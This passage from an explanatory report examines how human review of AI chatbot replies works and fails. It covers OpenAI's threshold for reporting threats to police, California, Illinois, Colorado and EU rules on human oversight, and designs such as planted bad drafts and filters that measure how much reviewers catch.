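The first account is harder to classify, because OpenAI and the victims' lawyers disagree about what happened. O'Leary writes that the company did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for contacting the police. In the company's version, staff saw the conversations and judged them not dangerous enough to report, so the problem, in terms of signal detection theory, was a high threshold. O'Leary adds that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and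 timing of an attack, and that it would now report the same account. The conversations contain the same evidence as in June 2025, so OpenAI has lowered its threshold.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the head of global affairs had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

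The remedy depends on which account is true. If the staff misjudged the danger, clearer criteria and advice from mental health experts could help, and O'Leary says OpenAI has introduced both. If the investigators were right and their superiors overruled them, improving the investigators' judgment would have changed nothing. They would have been able to monitor but would have lacked the authority to intervene, a problem Gaube and colleagues warn about. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter who makes the final decision.

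A requirement that danger be imminent is also least likely to be met when an attack is still months away, which is when a company has the most time to prevent it.

Lowering the threshold also means reporting more people who pose no threat. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts for violent content and ten of the users are planning an attack. If staff report 80% of those ten and 5% of the others, the police receive eight justified reports and about 500 unjustified ones. Each unjustified report exposes somebody's private conversations and may bring officers to their door. OpenAI gave such harms as a reason for caution, according to Financial Express. The need to report an account is also much clearer after its owner has killed eight people than before the attack. O'Leary's letter contains no figures on how many accounts staff review or report, so outsiders can't tell how many more people the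 new criteria affect.

We also don't know whether a report would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and at one point firearms were temporarily removed from her family's home. A warning about her conversations might have led police to look into her case again, or they might have decided, as OpenAI did, that there was too little to act on.

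People have blamed chatbots for violence or suicide in many cases besides Tumbler Ridge. Bond counts more than 30 earlier lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies, and Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. A case is a failure of human review only if staff read the conversations beforehand, and Bond reports that they did only for Tumbler Ridge. If nobody read the others, the software may have failed to flag them, or they may have contained nothing a reviewer would have recognised as a warning.

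## Laws and designs meant to make the human check work

Nobody read the replies from Tessa or Air Canada's chatbot before users received them. Several recent laws require a qualified person to take part in sensitive conversations, or reward organisations that include one. They contain much less about how well that person must check the AI's work. Designers of review software have ways to improve the check, but researchers have tested few of them on conversations.

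### California's waiver for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and to explain in the message how to contact a human. The AI notice goes at the beginning of a letter or email and stays on screen throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments or bills don't need the notice.

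AB 3030 requires neither the notice nor the contact details if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't define that phrase, set a minimum review time, require a record of the review, or oblige the provider to look at what the patient wrote. The exemption may therefore apply even if a nurse only glances at the chest-pain draft and clicks "approve". The man would then be worse informed than if nobody had reviewed the AI's reply, because an unreviewed reply would have included the notice and a way to contact a person.

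The law doesn't specify when the provider must read the message either. Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024) interprets it as requiring review before sending. This is the sensible reading, because the software must either include or omit the notice when it sends the reply. A clinic that uses live supervision or reviews messages after sending would still have to label the AI's messages.

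AB 3030 doesn't require clinics to review anything, but a second law, AB 1979, restricts how they use AI. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), it completed its passage on 30 September 2026 and bars clinics from having AI independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence. Clinics must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. An earlier version would have required the professional to exercise that judgment when approving a decision. The change matters for approval queues because a nurse who approves forty drafts without thinking about them still has the ability to exercise judgment.

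The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Mia Bonta, as writing that a human in the loop "is not a panacea". She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased AI model advised them.

### Laws on AI in therapy

Illinois relies more on restricting AI than on human review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI interact directly with clients in any therapeutic communication, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. AI may produce treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

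A therapy chatbot would break this rule even under a therapist's close live supervision. It is less clear whether a therapist may have ChatGPT draft a supportive email and then send it. The AI never contacts the client, but the act permits therapists to use AI only for administrative and supplementary tasks, and excludes therapeutic communication from both. If that exclusion covers the draft, sending it would be unlawful even if the therapist had carefully reviewed and approved it.

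The strictest rule applies to the people best qualified to check an AI draft, because the act exempts peer support. Services like Koko and TalkLife could probably still offer AI drafts to untrained helpers.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* allows more, letting AI take part in therapeutic communication if the therapist and the client are interacting at the same time. It requires "active participation", which explicitly excludes reviewing an interaction afterwards. A therapist who watched in silence, as the physicians supervising AMIE did, would probably not meet this requirement. The governor signed the bill on 3 June 2026 and it took effect on 12 August, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026).

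Unlike Illinois, Colorado also exempts research overseen by an ethics board, so a trial like Therabot's could still measure how often staff catch harmful replies. Self-help tools are exempt too if they don't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they don't replace clinical care. These tools can be fully automated, even if some users are in crisis.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as other states with new laws this year. California's governor vetoed a similar bill, SB 903, on 30 September (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The office of its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, described the bill as a ban on AI providing or advertising therapy, with standards for how professionals may use AI.

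### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives more detail about what a reviewer needs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

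Making overseers aware of automation bias may not protect them from it, since planted errors misled even physicians who had trained in using AI. Their awareness is also hard to verify. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is not yet an agreed way to tell when oversight is effective or when overseers have recognised their own bias.

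Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the act focuses on the companies providing AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the chest-pain case, the AI company can put a warning on the nurse's screen, but the clinic decides that she must approve forty messages before she goes home.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It has no equivalent rule for conversations.

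None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment of 27 July 2026 postponed them. The start date for stand-alone systems with a listed high-risk use moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws is now 2 August 2028.

A chatbot's classification depends mainly on its intended use, and conversing alone doesn't make it high-risk. The table can therefore give only the likely classification.

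| Conversational system | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that triages emergency patients | Yes, a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Tutor that assesses students and uses the results to steer their learning | Yes, a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic chatbot that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | Yes, as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Airline chatbot that answers questions about refunds | No | Not covered |
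| General-purpose chatbot that some people use for emotional support | Usually not | Usually not covered |

An AI that drafts replies to every kind of patient message is hard to classify, because its maker may intend it as a writing aid, but it will eventually draft a reply to a patient who reports chest pain.

### Do oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they give a false sense of security. He argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies fail to prevent harm. They also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections to a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it. This makes it easier for the agency and its supplier to avoid responsibility.

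Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

Green was writing about government decisions, but his argument applies well to AB 3030's waiver. A clinic can drop the AI notice once a provider has read the message, even if the clinic has no evidence that its providers catch dangerous drafts. His argument is less relevant to Illinois's ban on therapy chatbots, because that rule doesn't depend on how well a reviewer performs.

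In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. If the man with chest pain died, the clinic's records would show that the nurse approved the reply, but they might not show how many other messages she had to answer that evening.

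California's governor vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. The bill would have prevented a company or clinic sued over a clinical AI system from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker had failed to override it (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). It would also have protected workers from retaliation by employers. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), in its analysis of an earlier version, recorded a concern that this protection might free employees from all professional accountability. Legislators then added that workers must still meet the usual standard of care.

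That worry has some support in theory. A nurse who faces no consequences for missing a problem has less reason to spend time checking. But if she carries all the blame, the clinic has less reason to give her that time. Holding both responsible gives each a reason to prevent harm, which is roughly what the amended bill attempted.

Defenders of human review can argue that it adds accountability even when it misses errors. A licensed nurse has duties to the patient, and a board can discipline her for neglecting them. She can also explain a decision to the patient and correct it. But accountability doesn't require a reviewer. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer although no employee had checked it.

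A better reply is that organisations can improve the human check. Green asks for evidence that oversight works, so a clinic would answer much of his objection if it measured what share of problems its nurses catch and acted on the result.

### Planting known bad drafts

A clinic can measure the hit rate by mixing drafts it knows to be harmful into the nurse's queue and counting how many she stops. If she approves one, the software blocks it, tells her what she missed and shows her the real draft. This feedback helps because reviewers otherwise seldom learn about their misses.

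Airports use a similar method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards which threats were artificial.

The planted drafts must be rare to give a realistic hit rate. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search crowded images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading drafts is a different task, but reviewers probably also miss a larger share of the planted drafts when they are rare.

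Suppose a clinic plants one bad draft in every 200. After 10,000 drafts, the nurses have seen 50 planted drafts and stopped 30 of them. The estimated share they catch is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. With 200 planted drafts, the interval would narrow to 53–67%. A large clinic could collect that many in a few months, while a small practice might need years.

The result applies only to the kinds of error the clinic plants. If it plants wrong drug names, it will learn little about whether nurses notice missing emergency advice. Drafts that caused trouble make better tests than invented ones, which nurses might learn to recognise. Researchers have planted errors in experiments, including the one on emissions figures, but none of the hospitals and schools described earlier reported planting any in a working queue.

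### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

A clinic can reduce anchoring by having the nurse assess the patient's message before she sees the draft. She might click "emergency", "today" or "routine", which takes a few seconds. The software could then hold any draft whose advice is less urgent than her assessment. This would flag drafts that omit urgent advice, an error that is otherwise hard to notice.

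Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer. They asked 199 participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but people disliked the designs that worked best. Nurses who find an extra step annoying may click any answer to get past it.

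In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if veterinary radiologists record their own findings before seeing the AI's. Among the 19 participants, those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for disagreeing than a better ability to detect the AI's errors. A lower threshold may be worthwhile for urgent symptoms.

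### Marking doubtful passages

Software can highlight the parts of a draft most likely to be wrong, so that the nurse spends her limited time on those. This helps only if the highlights are in the right places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers AI-written code with different kinds of highlighting. The programmers worked faster and made more focused edits when the highlights marked words that a separate model predicted people would edit, but highlighting words to which the AI had assigned a low probability brought no benefit.

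The AI's uncertainty may be a poor guide in medicine too, since AMIE's confidence rose during chats whether or not its leading diagnosis was right. Highlighting is more reliable when the software marks something it can identify with certainty, as when it showed the ophthalmologists which words had changed after an instruction.

Highlighting could make omissions harder to catch. The chest-pain draft contains no wrong sentence to mark, and a page without marks looks safe. Unmarked cancers were easy to overlook in the eye-tracking study of breast screening. It might be safer to highlight the patient's message, such as his words about pain spreading into his arm.

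### A second automated checker

A second AI system can examine each draft before the nurse opens it. If the checker catches a share k of the harmful drafts, the nurse catches a share h, and their misses are unrelated, then together they catch

1 − (1 − k)(1 − h)

With k at 50% and h at 60%, the nurse and the checker together catch 80%. The nurse may be less careful because she knows about the checker. If her hit rate fell to 40%, they would still catch 70%. The checker would stop helping only if her rate fell to 20%, because together they would then catch 60%, the same as she catches without it.

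The real gain is probably smaller, because AI checkers and people are likely to miss the same kinds of errors. Both tend to miss omissions, for example. Stanford's checker was not very accurate, but one with a narrower task might do better. It could check only whether the patient's message mentions any of twenty emergency symptoms and whether the draft advises urgent care.

### Limits on simultaneous chats and a sending delay

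Because messages arrive unevenly, a tutor should have fewer chats than the fan-out formula allows. Suppose each chat needs the tutor's attention a quarter of the time. When a message arrives in one of two chats, there is a 25% chance that the other also needs attention. With four chats, the chance that at least one of the other three does is about 58%. A limit of two would therefore give the tutor more time to think, but would leave the tutor idle for some minutes.

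To choose a limit, a service could plant bad drafts in simulated chats and vary the number of chats from one to four.

A short sending delay gives a live supervisor a chance to stop the first harmful message. The delay should be longer for longer replies, so that the supervisor has time to read and consider them. Patients may hardly mind the wait. Mo's patients took about a minute to write back, and holding each of Mo's four messages in a typical chat for 40 seconds would have added less than three minutes.

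A delay helps little if the supervisor is busy with another chat when it ends. A service could hold messages about dangerous symptoms until she approves them and send the rest automatically.

### Sending only risky messages to a person

When a service has too many messages for people to read, it can use a filter to choose which ones they review. If the filter flags 80% of harmful messages and the reviewer stops 60% of those, the service stops 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of all harmful messages. Having the reviewer check every message is better only if the reviewer would then stop more than 48% of the harmful ones.

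Whether it does depends on how long the reviewer spends reading. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and that the filter also flags 10% of the acceptable ones. The reviewer then reads 1,070 messages, about one in 13 of them harmful. Suppose also, as in Lijo's model, that she takes one minute on average to find a fault, so after t minutes she has found a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of the faults. The table shows how much reading each arrangement would take.

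| Messages reviewed | Time on each | Total time | Harmful messages stopped, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only | 55 seconds | 16 hours | 48 |
| All | 55 seconds | 153 hours | 60 |
| All | 39 seconds | 109 hours | 48 |
| All | 6 seconds | 16 hours | 9 |

With 16 hours of staff time, selective review stops about five times as many harmful messages as skimming everything. A service with 153 hours would do better to read everything. Under selective review, even a perfect reviewer can't stop the 20 harmful messages that the filter doesn't flag.

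The loss from selective review may be smaller than the table suggests if the filter and the reviewer tend to miss the same harmful messages. Suppose a reviewer who reads every message for 55 seconds catches 70% of the harmful messages the filter would flag and 20% of the others. She stops 60, including 56 that the filter would flag. If she left the unflagged messages unread, she would miss only four that she would otherwise have caught. But those four may include the subtle omissions that a clinic most wants a person to find.

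Filters can also fail in ways their designers didn't expect, as the ChatGPT Health and HAILEY filters did. A service therefore has to measure what its filter misses, and a small audit of unflagged messages won't do that. In the example, 20 of the 8,930 unflagged messages are harmful, so a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. Running 100 known harmful messages through the filter takes minutes and directly estimates the share it flags, provided they resemble the harmful messages real users will receive.
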